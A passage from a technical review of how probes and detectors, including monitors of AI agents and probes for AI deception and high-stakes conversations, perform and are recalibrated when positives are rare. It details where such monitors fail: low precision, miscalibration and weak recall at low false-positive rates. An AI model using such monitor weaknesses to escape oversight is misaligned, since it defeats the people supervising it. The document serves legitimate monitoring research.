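| 10 | 3.03 | 0.990 | 49% | 1,200 | 514 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 0.909 | 77% | 11,700 | 232 | 6.2% |
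| 999 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 93% | 66,700 | 67 | 1.4% |

When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold gives a total loss equal to about 35,000 false alarms. Thresholds of 1.50 and 3.80 give losses of 73,000 and 79,000, and never flagging gives 100,000. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is bad. About 94% of flags at the best threshold are false, but the probe still removes nearly two thirds of the loss from having no monitor.

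How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that calling a customer back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. The rule also assumes that the thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists alarm fatigue, where overloaded staff start to overlook real positives, among the harms. If that happens, a lower threshold can lose detections that are counted as successes in the formula, and the best threshold is higher than the one in the table.

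Flores and colleagues note that an operator can apply the rule as long as cases above the cut have a true probability above the critical value and cases below the cut have a lower one. The probe therefore doesn't need to be calibrated everywhere. But if the base rate or the costs are uncertain, it has to be calibrated across the whole range of cuts that might be best.

### Why results on a balanced test set mislead

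Like precision, accuracy and F1 depend on the mixture in the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are. For the running example, the three measures are:

| | Cut at 1.50 | Cut at 3.80 | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half positive | 93.3% | 60.6% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 0.1% positive | 93.3% | 99.91% | 99.90% |
| Precision, half positive | 93.3% | 99.97% | none |
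| Precision, 0.1% positive | 1.4% | 75% | none |
| F1, half positive | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0 |
| F1, 0.1% positive | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0 |

On the balanced test set, accuracy and F1 are both much higher with a threshold of 1.50 than with 3.80, but at the deployment base rate both are higher with 3.80. Anyone who tunes a threshold for accuracy or F1 on balanced data will therefore choose one that is far too low for deployment, unless misses are extremely harmful.

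Accuracy at the deployment base rate is not much help either, because a detector that never flags anything scores 99.90%. Precision on balanced data looks good for almost any detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that when nearly every candidate is positive, even a badly broken detector has near-perfect precision. F1 can also look good on balanced data, where flagging every case scores 0.67.

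Precision still ranks fixed detectors in the same order at every base rate, because it depends on the detector only through TPR/FPR. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that look for fabricated references in papers. One of them, GPT-5.1, had a precision of 4.0% at a base rate of 2%, which means it flagged fabricated references at only about twice the rate it flagged genuine ones.

Benchmarks rarely contain a realistic proportion of positives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that benchmark designers set the share of misuse far above any deployment rate, so a benchmark F1 gives little information about deployed behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor AI agents. In the test sets that contained both classes, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share.

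AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of positives, but it averages over all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it flags 19.2% of negatives, so at a base rate of 2% it raises about 12 false alarms for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

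Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ greatly in precision. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a language model whether an agent is still pursuing its user's goal, on two different models. On a benchmark of recorded agent runs, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own yes-or-no rule, the Llama version caught about 90% of attacks and flagged 17.3% of benign runs, while the Claude version caught about 88% and flagged 3.8%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

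A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at a low false positive rate (FPR). *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects when AI agents falsify things. That probe catches 56.8% of deceptive runs at a per-turn FPR of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. False alarms accumulate over a long run, so the FPR for whole runs would be higher. The probe in the running example has almost the same AUROC, 0.983, but catches 75% of positives at an FPR of 1%.

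The stricter of these thresholds does worse than randomly discarding half the flags from the looser one. Axelsson points out that anyone can build a new detector by applying an existing one at random, which sets a minimum standard for every threshold. Here, keeping the threshold with the 2% FPR and discarding each flag with probability one half would also give an FPR of 1%, but it would catch at least 28.4% of the deceptive runs instead of 18.9%. Unless the 18.9% is due to chance, the highest scores in this test belong disproportionately to neutral turns.

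### Evaluating over a range of base rates

Suppose the operator in the running example uses the threshold that minimizes total errors at each base rate. Compared with never flagging, the probe then reduces errors by 87% at a base rate of 50%, by 37% at 1%, by 14% at 0.1% and by 3% at 0.01%. Its AUROC is 0.983 at every base rate. Developers rarely know the base rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating which ones are assumed. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases.

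Such a report can use the same test data for every base rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured TPR and FPR on all their test data and put them into the precision formula for each base rate from 1% to 10%. In an earlier version of the study, they discarded positives until the test set had the intended base rate. Discarding them made the confidence interval for one summary of precision about two and a half times as wide at a base rate of 2%.

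Flores and colleagues propose a single score that covers a range of base rates and accounts for costs. They observe that familiar metrics already average over base rates, but not usefully. Accuracy uses only one base rate and treats both errors as equally costly. For a calibrated classifier, AUROC is an average of accuracy over many base rates, but the weight on each base rate depends on the classifier's own scores, so it differs between classifiers. Cross-entropy spreads the weight evenly on the log-odds scale, but over a range far too wide to be relevant.

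Flores and colleagues propose a score for which the user chooses the relative cost of false positives and false negatives, along with lower and upper bounds for the base rate. The score is the average net benefit between those bounds. Net benefit is one point for each true positive plus a number of points, set by the cost ratio, for each true negative. The average weights base rates uniformly in log-odds, so if the bounds are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues prove that this average equals a version of cross-entropy in which probabilities outside the relevant range are clipped to its ends, so miscalibration affects the score only where it could change a decision.

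Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But when they compared the groups at equal death rates, accuracy was lower for African American patients across the whole range of rates. The predictions were better at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but were badly miscalibrated for this group. The public dataset was too small to support a general conclusion about the two groups.

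The score optimistically assumes that a probe's operator knows the base rate and corrects for it. At each base rate in the range, it adjusts the probe's probabilities for that exact rate before applying the threshold. An operator who uses a probe trained on balanced data and leaves the threshold at 0.5, without this correction, will do worse.

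## What have experiments on balanced training found?

In simulations with logistic regression, balancing the training data raises the log-odds by almost exactly the amount that Bayes' rule predicts, and it doesn't improve the model's ranking of examples. There is less evidence on probes. In the most detailed measurement, a probe's calibration became much worse on a new benchmark where positives were rarer, but the lower base rate can explain less than half of the error.

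### Logistic regression on patient data

A linear probe is a logistic regression, so clinical risk models that are also logistic regressions offer a close comparison. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated patients whose risk of an event was a logistic function of 3 to 24 measurements. The event affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients, and each training set held 2,500 or 5,000 patients. The team trained models on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by discarding negatives at random (undersampling), repeating positives at random (oversampling) or creating artificial positives with SMOTE. They did this 2,000 times for each combination of settings and tested the models on 100,000 new patients with the original event rate.

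Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that one must add to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction correct. A negative value means that the predictions are too high. Without balancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, they came out close to the theoretical values:

| Event rate | Predicted intercept, ln(π/(1−π)) | Observed medians after balancing |
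|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, so the agreement mainly shows that training sets of this size are large enough for the theory to hold. Re-estimating only the intercept on the original, unbalanced data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03. This failed in one scenario, where undersampling left only about 25 positives and 25 negatives to train a model with 24 inputs. Plain logistic regression could separate so few examples perfectly and did not converge, but a version with an L2 penalty did. Probes often have more weights than training examples, so this scenario resembles their situation more than the others do.

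Balancing did not improve ranking to offset the damage. The median AUROC was never higher with balancing than without it. Undersampling often reduced AUROC, especially when events were rare, training sets were small and there were many inputs. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made predictions too extreme in both directions, which changing the intercept cannot fix.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, a fifth of them malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. Since 19.2% of the training cases were malignant, the theory predicts −1.44.

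Suppose a doctor refers patients whose estimated risk is at least 30%. If the estimated log-odds are 1.44 too high, the doctor will refer patients whose true risk is about 9% or higher. The study measured the effect of such errors by net benefit, which here means one point for each true positive minus t/(1−t) points for each false positive, where t is the risk threshold. At thresholds of 30% or higher, the models trained on balanced data scored below zero, which is worse than treating nobody.

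At the default threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data caught only 31% of malignant tumours, with a specificity (the share of benign tumours it left unflagged) of 96%. The balanced models caught about 70% at the same threshold, with a specificity of about 76%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in its training data, gave much the same result as balancing.

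### Tree ensembles react differently

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compares balancing methods on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the ECE for each dataset, averaged over both kinds of model and ten random seeds:

| Dataset | Negatives per positive | No balancing | Class weights | SMOTE | Undersampling |
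|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| credit-g | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| phoneme | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| adult | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| yeast_ml8 | 70.1 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

Undersampling raises the ECE by far the most, while class weights hardly raise it. The paper therefore recommends class weights to anyone who needs calibrated probabilities. That advice would be wrong for most linear probes, because class weights distort the probabilities of a logistic regression as much as undersampling does.

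The difference probably comes from how the trees fit their data. Where possible, the random forests in the study keep splitting the training examples until each final group contains only one class. A group of only negatives has a positive share of zero however the negatives are weighted, so reweighting changes little. A probe with enough parameters to separate its training classes could behave partly like this too, because examples it already classifies confidently add little to the loss. For a probe that cannot separate its classes, the results on logistic regression are the better guide.

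The cause of the 0.395 ECE on yeast_ml8 is disputed. That dataset contains only 34 positives, so undersampling leaves about 50 training examples. To test whether the small sample caused the high ECE, the study trained a random forest on a balanced random subset of the same size and got an ECE of 0.397. It concludes that the high ECE comes mostly from the lack of data, not from undersampling itself.

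However, the control was half positive, like the undersampled data, so it cannot separate the effect of the small sample from that of the wrong base rate. A model that learns almost nothing from 50 examples will return something close to the share of positives in its training data. If that share is 50% and the true one is 1.4%, the ECE will approach 0.486. If the 50 examples had come from the original data, they would have included fewer than one positive on average. A model that always returned zero would be useless for finding positives, but its ECE would be only 0.014. The small sample harms calibration so much here because it comes with the wrong base rate.

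The study also tested ways to recalibrate the SMOTE models. On the gradient-boosting models, the analytic correction for the changed prior raised the average ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, and from 0.035 to 0.082 on the adult dataset. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out labelled data to fit a non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities, cut the average ECE to 0.026. But AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because the method requires setting aside some of the training data.

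The paper attributes the failed correction to the artificial positives, but the correction could instead have failed because it was too large. SMOTE had barely raised the ECE of these ensembles, so subtracting the full theoretical amount may have made the probabilities too low. Applying the correction to the class-weighted models would help distinguish the two explanations, since weighting adds no artificial examples. The study tested the correction only on SMOTE and relied on earlier work for the claim that it repairs undersampling.

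### Probes with only a few positives

The clinical simulations suggest that discarding negatives does the most harm when positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on probes. They trained some on Gemma-2-9b activations to recognise spam in the Enron e-mails, and others on Llama-3.3-70B activations to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model into contradicting its own beliefs. For each number of positives, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all available negatives (1,750 for the e-mails and 340 for MASK).

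The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%. The last row applies the e-mail probes to text messages, which they had not seen in training:

| Test set | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
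| Enron e-mails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly help on the kind of data used for training. With 50 or more, the gain in AUROC nearly disappears, although recall on MASK still improves by about as much as it does with ten or fewer. On text messages, recall falls in both ranges, so a developer who expects deployment to differ from the training data can't rely on the gain. The probe may learn more from the extra negatives about ordinary office e-mail than about spam in general.

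For the linear probes, both of the study's conditions, which it calls balanced and imbalanced, are balanced training in the sense used here, because Tyagi and Heimersheim used balanced class weights. They were therefore comparing weighting the classes with discarding surplus negatives, and weighting did better when positives were scarce. The attention probes, which learn how much importance to give each token, had no class weighting in the listed settings. Their AUROC was worse when the surplus negatives were included, and they often had high recall on e-mails when trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

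The experiment leaves calibration untested. Every test set was half positive, and both measures depend only on the order of the scores.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam e-mails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real positives would have. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, and some of the generated e-mails were very similar to each other. Like SMOTE, this method changes the distribution of positives, so its effect on calibration could be hard to predict from the class proportions alone.

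### A video probe on a new benchmark

Ben-Ami and colleagues measured how an actual change in base rate affects a probe's probabilities. Their probe detects whether a video model has seen enough evidence, which they call readiness. They trained it on 3,059 video windows of 16 seconds each, 68.8% of which were ready. They then applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a benchmark for models that watch video as it arrives, where only 13.1% of the 3,913 windows they scored were ready.

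The probe still ranked windows fairly well on OVO-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.783 on held-out videos from the original source and 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But its probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.94, with an ECE of 0.808. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 99.3% of the windows as ready, and only 13.8% of those were. The best threshold for OVO-Bench gave an accuracy of 86.8%.

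To see how many labels a repair would take, Ben-Ami and colleagues drew eight videos at random from the new benchmark, used their labels to choose a new threshold and tested it on the remaining videos. They repeated this 200 times. One method re-estimated the intercept, and the other chose the threshold that maximised TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's J. The table gives accuracy on OVO-Bench and three other test sets:

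| Test set | Share ready | Original threshold | New intercept, 8 videos | Youden's J, 8 videos | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 69.6% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 59.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

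Eight labelled videos were enough to bring accuracy almost to its maximum, provided they were used to adjust the intercept. Choosing the threshold by Youden's J did much worse because J weights the two classes equally, however rare one of them is. The resulting threshold would minimise errors only if half the windows were ready.

The last column shows that the repaired accuracy means little. A rule that calls every window "not ready" comes within about a percentage point of the probe's accuracy, and on OVO-Bench it beats the best threshold by 0.13 points. The search evidently didn't include a threshold above the highest score, which would have tied with the rule. At these base rates, a probe with an AUROC of about 0.75 has few cases where "ready" is more likely to be right, and ranking the others well doesn't improve its accuracy. As Ben-Ami and colleagues point out, the real benefit of the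 labels is that they remove a hazard. A system that relied on the unrepaired probe would have answered nearly every question at the first opportunity.

The same comparison covered twelve test sets. In seven of them, between 13% and 29% of the windows were ready, and the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos closed about 93% of that gap. In the other five, exactly half the windows were ready and the gap was only 0.8 points. Choosing a new threshold from eight videos made accuracy slightly worse there, presumably because so few labels give a noisy estimate. An operator therefore needs some idea of the base rate to know whether a new threshold will help.

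### How much of the error comes from the base rate?

Ben-Ami and colleagues conclude that the gain from the repair is entirely a base-rate effect. The contrast between the seven test sets and the five supports this, but the error on OVO-Bench is too large for label shift to be the only cause.

Under pure label shift, the average output on ready windows, m₁, and the average on not-ready windows, m₀, would both stay the same. Only their proportions would change:

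average output = π·m₁ + (1−π)·m₀

With 13.1% of windows ready, the probe's average output can reach 0.94 only if m₀, its average on windows that are not ready, is at least 0.93, even if every ready window scores 1. Most windows at the source were ready, so the average there would have been even higher. But a probe calibrated on the source data would have averaged 0.688 there, and moving to a population with fewer ready windows could only have lowered that average.

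The probe's training makes the discrepancy larger. Ben-Ami and colleagues used balanced class weights, so the base rate built into the probe was 50% rather than 68.8%. Fitting the intercept of such a probe makes m₀ and m₁ sum to 1 on the training data, so m₀ must be below 0.5 if ready windows score higher on average. Label shift alone could then have produced an average output of at most 0.5 on OVO-Bench, and an ECE of at most 0.5 − 0.131, or about 0.37. The measured ECE was more than twice that.

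For the Fine-grained Action test, where 27.3% of cases were ready, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.227. The measured ECE was 0.334.

Either the activations within each class changed between the two datasets, or the probe was already badly miscalibrated on new videos from the source dataset. The second looks much less likely, because it would require the probe's scores for not-ready windows to average below 0.5 in training and above 0.9 on unseen videos from the same collection. Ben-Ami and colleagues report an ECE of 0.10 to 0.14 on three evaluations within their own datasets, which is far below 0.8, although they consider it too high for a deployed trigger.

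Correcting for the true base rate would not have fixed the probe either. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 13.1% means subtracting 1.9 from the log-odds, which turns an output of 0.9 into 0.57. On OVO-Bench, 3,093 of the 3,913 windows scored above 0.9, so the corrected probe would still have called all of them ready. At most 511 of them were, which limits its accuracy to 34%. Using eight labelled videos to adjust the intercept worked much better because it corrected for the whole error, whatever its cause.

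Several things other than the base rate changed between the two datasets. The source footage came from four collections of short or first-person videos, while OVO-Bench uses tutorials and films. OVO-Bench also defines readiness differently, and its questions require a yes or no, whereas the source questions offered two or four answer options. The change in question format could matter a great deal because the probe reads the activations at the final token of the prompt. If a new prompt format moved every activation vector by the same amount d, the log-odds of every window would change by w·d. The windows would stay in the same order, but all the probabilities could be far too high. Neither AUROC nor a repair that re-estimates only the intercept can distinguish this shift from a wrong base rate. Ben-Ami and colleagues did not test whether such a shift occurred.

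The other shifted test sets, NExT-GQA and ActivityNet, may include harder negatives than the training data. Ben-Ami and colleagues leave out windows that contain only part of the evidence when they train a probe on fixed-length windows, but they keep such windows and count them as not ready when they evaluate a policy for deciding when to answer. If the two test sets follow the second rule, these windows would explain part of the gap in accuracy.

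### A probe whose outputs are too low

The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) were miscalibrated even on balanced test sets, so balanced training is not the only source of miscalibration. These probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples in pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. The six test sets came from other sources, including medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers, and half of each set was high-stakes.

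The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but on most test sets the predicted probabilities were lower than the actual share of high-stakes conversations. A difference in base rates cannot explain this, because positives made up about half of both the training and the test data. The correction for a changed prior would therefore be close to zero.

The change from synthetic to real text is a more likely cause. Calibration was especially poor on the mental-health posts, where the probes' AUROC was also low compared with other monitors. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the probes had not properly learned what high stakes are in these posts. Calibration also looked poor on one set of medical dialogues, but with only 86 test examples, the curve was too noisy to conclude much from. All these results were measured against labels from GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers about 87%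 of the time.

If such a probe were deployed where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the change in base rate would make its log-odds too high by 6.9, but its underestimate on balanced data would partly offset that error. A developer who corrected only the underestimate would therefore make the deployed probabilities worse. In an online summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues write that poor calibration need not matter for filtering but would need correcting before the probe was used to inform decisions that affect users.

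Their filtering experiment shows how a balanced test set can hide a problem even when nobody uses the probabilities. They sent the conversations that the probe was least sure about to a larger, more expensive model. Because the probe was miscalibrated, they could not identify these conversations by an output near 0.5, so they chose those closest to the median score. The median lies roughly where the two classes meet on a balanced test set, but when positives are rare, it is the score of an ordinary negative. The same method would then send ordinary negatives to the larger model instead of the conversations the probe was least sure about.

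The running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives N(3,1), illustrates the difference. If half the cases are positive, the middle 10% of scores contains 10% of all positives, including those hardest for the probe to classify. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the middle 10% contains only about 0.1% of the positives, and nearly all the cases sent to the larger model would be ones the probe had already classified correctly. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for deployment, where they would instead send on the conversations that the probe flags as high-stakes.

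## How is a probe corrected when the deployment base rate is known?

An operator who knows the deployment base rate π can correct a probe trained on balanced data by subtracting ln((1−π)/π) from its logit. At a base rate of one in a thousand, this lowers an output of 0.9 to about 0.009. The correction needs no retraining, but it gives the right probability only if the probe is calibrated on balanced data and nothing except the base rate differs between that data and deployment. Many probes are not calibrated on balanced data, so developers usually need to calibrate them before applying the correction.

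### Four ways to write the correction

Let s be the output of a balanced probe and p the corrected probability. On the log-odds scale,

ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(s/(1−s)) − ln((1−π)/π)

For a linear probe, the correction lowers the intercept b. If the training data were not balanced, the shift is the deployment prior log-odds minus the training prior log-odds, as Guéneau and colleagues prove for any two mixtures. Moving from a base rate of 1% to 0.1%, for example, lowers every logit by 2.3.

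Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, work with probabilities instead. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. With balanced training, this gives

p = (π/0.5)·s / [(π/0.5)·s + ((1−π)/0.5)·(1−s)]

The same recipe works for any number of classes.

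Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a theorem for moving from an old base rate b to a new one b′. If s is correct at the old rate, the correct probability at the new one is

p = b′·(s − s·b) / (b − s·b + b′·s − b·b′)

The fourth version comes from work on undersampling by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015). Suppose a developer has data with the deployment base rate, keeps every positive and keeps a random share β of the negatives. Then

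p = β·s / (β·s − s + 1)

Balancing data with a base rate of π requires β = π/(1−π), which is 1/999 when π is 0.001. For an output of 0.9, the four calculations are:

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | 2.197 − 6.907 = −4.710, then the sigmoid | 0.0089 |
| Saerens and colleagues | 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.1998) | 0.0089 |
| Elkan | 0.00045 / (0.5 − 0.45 + 0.0009 − 0.0005) | 0.0089 |
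| Undersampling | 0.0009009 / (0.0009009 + 0.1) | 0.0089 |

They agree because they all give the same odds, p/(1−p) = s/(1−s) × π/(1−π). Here the odds are 9/999, or 1 to 111.

The undersampling formula restores the base rate of the data before balancing, which may not be the deployment base rate. For the software-engineering probe of Wolf and colleagues, β would be 0.26, and the formula would return the probe's outputs to the 20.6% base rate of its training data. If useful tasks were rarer than that in deployment, the operator would have to shift the prior again.

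Correcting the logit is also safer than correcting a stored probability. A log file with three decimal places stores both 0.9996 and 0.99999 as 1.000. At a base rate of 0.001, the correction should change the first to 71% and the second to 99%, but the formulas return 1 for both rounded values.

An operator who only needs decisions can change the threshold without correcting the probe's outputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, flagging cases with a corrected probability above 10% is the same as flagging cases with an uncorrected output above 0.991.

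Saerens and colleagues tested the correction with known base rates on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and ran it on test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions, repeating the experiment ten times. When one class made up 10% of the test set, accuracy was 90.1% without correction, about the same as always predicting the other class. Correction raised accuracy to 94.0%, removing about two fifths of the errors. It made no difference on balanced test sets.

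### Calibrate first, then shift the prior

Elkan stresses that the theorem is about true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them. If only 75% of the cases a probe scores at 0.9 in balanced data are positive, the correction will start from 0.9 instead of 0.75. A developer can address this by first using held-out data with the training mix to map the probe's scores to correct probabilities for that mix, then shifting the prior to the deployment base rate.

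Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of classifier, is a common method for the first step. It fits a logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input. If the score is the logit z, the calibrated logit is

a + c·z

where a and c are the numbers that minimise cross-entropy on the held-out data. An overconfident probe gets a c below 1, which pulls its outputs towards the middle.

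Calibration has to come before the base-rate shift. Suppose a is 0 and c is 0.5. Calibration then turns an output of 0.9 into 0.75, and the shift to a base rate of 0.001 turns that into 0.003. If the developer shifted first, multiplying the log-odds by 0.5 would also halve the shift, and the result would be 0.087.

A common shortcut is to do both steps at once by fitting Platt scaling on the full, unbalanced data. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that this cannot calibrate a perfect balanced model if the regression takes the probability s as input instead of its logit. The correct log-odds are ln β + ln(s/(1−s)), which is not linear in s. Between s = 0.9 and s = 0.9999, the correct log-odds rise by 7.0 while s rises by only 0.1. A line steep enough to fit that stretch would rise by 28 between 0.5 and 0.9, where the correct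 increase is 2.2.

Using the logit as the input solves the problem for a perfect model. The original version works for models that push their probabilities towards 0.5 in one particular way. For general use, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the logit instead of a straight line. This approach did well throughout their simulations and in a case study on forest data.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of positives never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the held-out cases by score and gives each positive the value 1 and each negative the value 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two into a group and gives every case in it the group's average. It repeats this until the values never fall, which produces a step function from scores to probabilities.

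When isotonic regression is fitted on balanced data, the prior correction cannot correct the probability it assigns to the highest scores. Every held-out case above the highest-scoring negative is positive, so the top step has a value of exactly 1. *Beta calibration* describes isotonic regression using the curve of TPR against FPR, where the slope of each segment of the curve's convex hull is an empirical likelihood ratio. In the top segment, TPR rises while FPR stays at zero, so the estimated ratio is infinite and the probability stays at 1 whatever the base rate.

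In the running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives N(3,1), the highest of 1,000 held-out negatives scores about 3.24 on average. Among a million deployment cases with 1,000 positives, about 405 positives and 597 negatives score higher than that. All of these cases would get a corrected probability of 100%, although only about 40% are positive.

Platt scaling avoids infinite ratios by extending a straight line fitted mostly to lower scores, so its estimates at higher scores depend on the relationship staying linear. Holding out more negatives is a better remedy for both methods. The held-out set doesn't have to be balanced, because the developer can subtract the set's own prior log-odds.

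### Evidence for the two-step procedure

Sun, Song and Hero (2023) prove in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that the two steps give correct probabilities under label shift. If a function h turns each score into the correct probability for the source mix, and g is the prior correction, then g(h(score)) is the correct probability for the target mix. This holds for any score, even a poor one, but the result is the probability of a positive given only the score, which may be less informative than the probability given all the activations.

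They tested the procedure on simulated data in which negatives followed N(−2,1) and positives N(2,1). The classifier's logit was x, though the correct balanced logit is 4x, so its outputs were far too cautious. Half of the 1,000 source cases were positive on average, compared with a tenth of the 100 target cases. To recalibrate, they sorted the scores into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaced each score with the share of positives in its bin. The table gives squared errors averaged over the target population:

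| Method | Calibration error | Information lost by binning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on source data only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Shift the prior only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Recalibrate on target data only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Recalibrate on source, then shift | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Shifting the prior alone was worse than recalibrating alone. At x = 1, the raw output is 73%. The shift would lower it to 23%, but the true probability at the target base rate is 86%. Recalibrating on the 100 target cases gave fairly accurate probabilities, but it produced only a few wide bins, which grouped nearly all the positives with many negatives. The two-step procedure avoids this grouping because it uses the target labels only to estimate the base rate.

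Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the second step in isolation. Their two classes are overlapping normal distributions in two dimensions. Each class makes up half of the source population, while the target population is 20% first class and 80% second class. They use the best possible classifier for the source population, which is calibrated there by construction. About half of the source cases with an output between 0.4 and 0.6 belong to the second class. In the target population the odds of the second class are four times as high, so the true probability for those outputs runs from 73% to 86%. They then binned the scores of a classifier estimated from data. The correction moved its reliability curve from clearly off the diagonal to almost on it.

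Correcting for a shift to one positive in a thousand is much harder. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the error after correction by the sum of two terms, one for errors in the class weights and one for miscalibration on the source data. The second term grows with the ratio of the largest class weight to the smallest, which is 4 in their demonstration but 999 for a probe trained on balanced data and deployed at a base rate of 0.001.

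The bound covers the worst case, which for a probe is near an output of 1. The correction turns an output of 0.998 into 33% and an output of 0.9995 into 67%. To tell these apart, a developer has to know whether one in 500 or one in 2,000 of the balanced cases at that score is negative, which takes thousands of held-out cases with very high scores. Near an output of 0, the correction shrinks errors about a thousandfold.

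### Correcting during training

A developer can also build the deployment base rate into the loss. King and Zeng describe a method that weights each example by its class's share of the population divided by that class's share of the sample. For a balanced sample and a base rate of 0.001, positives get a weight of 0.002 and negatives 1.998. These are the same ratios that Saerens and colleagues apply to the outputs. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses a Bayesian method for the same purpose, correcting the posterior distribution over possible models for a known sampling rule.

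Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, add the prior to the logit inside the loss. In the two-class case, if a share ȳ of the training data is positive, the loss uses

p = σ(z + ln(ȳ/(1−ȳ)))

so the network learns a z that leaves out the prior. Their aim was to train on skewed data and do equally well on rare and common classes, for which one uses z alone. For calibrated probabilities in deployment, one adds ln(π/(1−π)) to z instead.

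On balanced data the added term is zero, so logit adjustment is the same as ordinary training. On unbalanced data it makes no difference to a fully trained linear probe with an unpenalized intercept, because the intercept shifts by exactly the added term. It can make a difference if the intercept is penalized or training stops early.

If the log likelihood ratio is linear in the activations and the sample is large, weighting and the intercept shift give the same probe. Weighting is noisier, because ordinary logistic regression already makes the best use of case-control data. King and Zeng note that weighting can do better when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large, because it fits the line where most deployment cases lie. In the earlier variant of the running example with more widely spread positives, the correct slope was about twice as large at the deployment boundary as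 at the balanced boundary.

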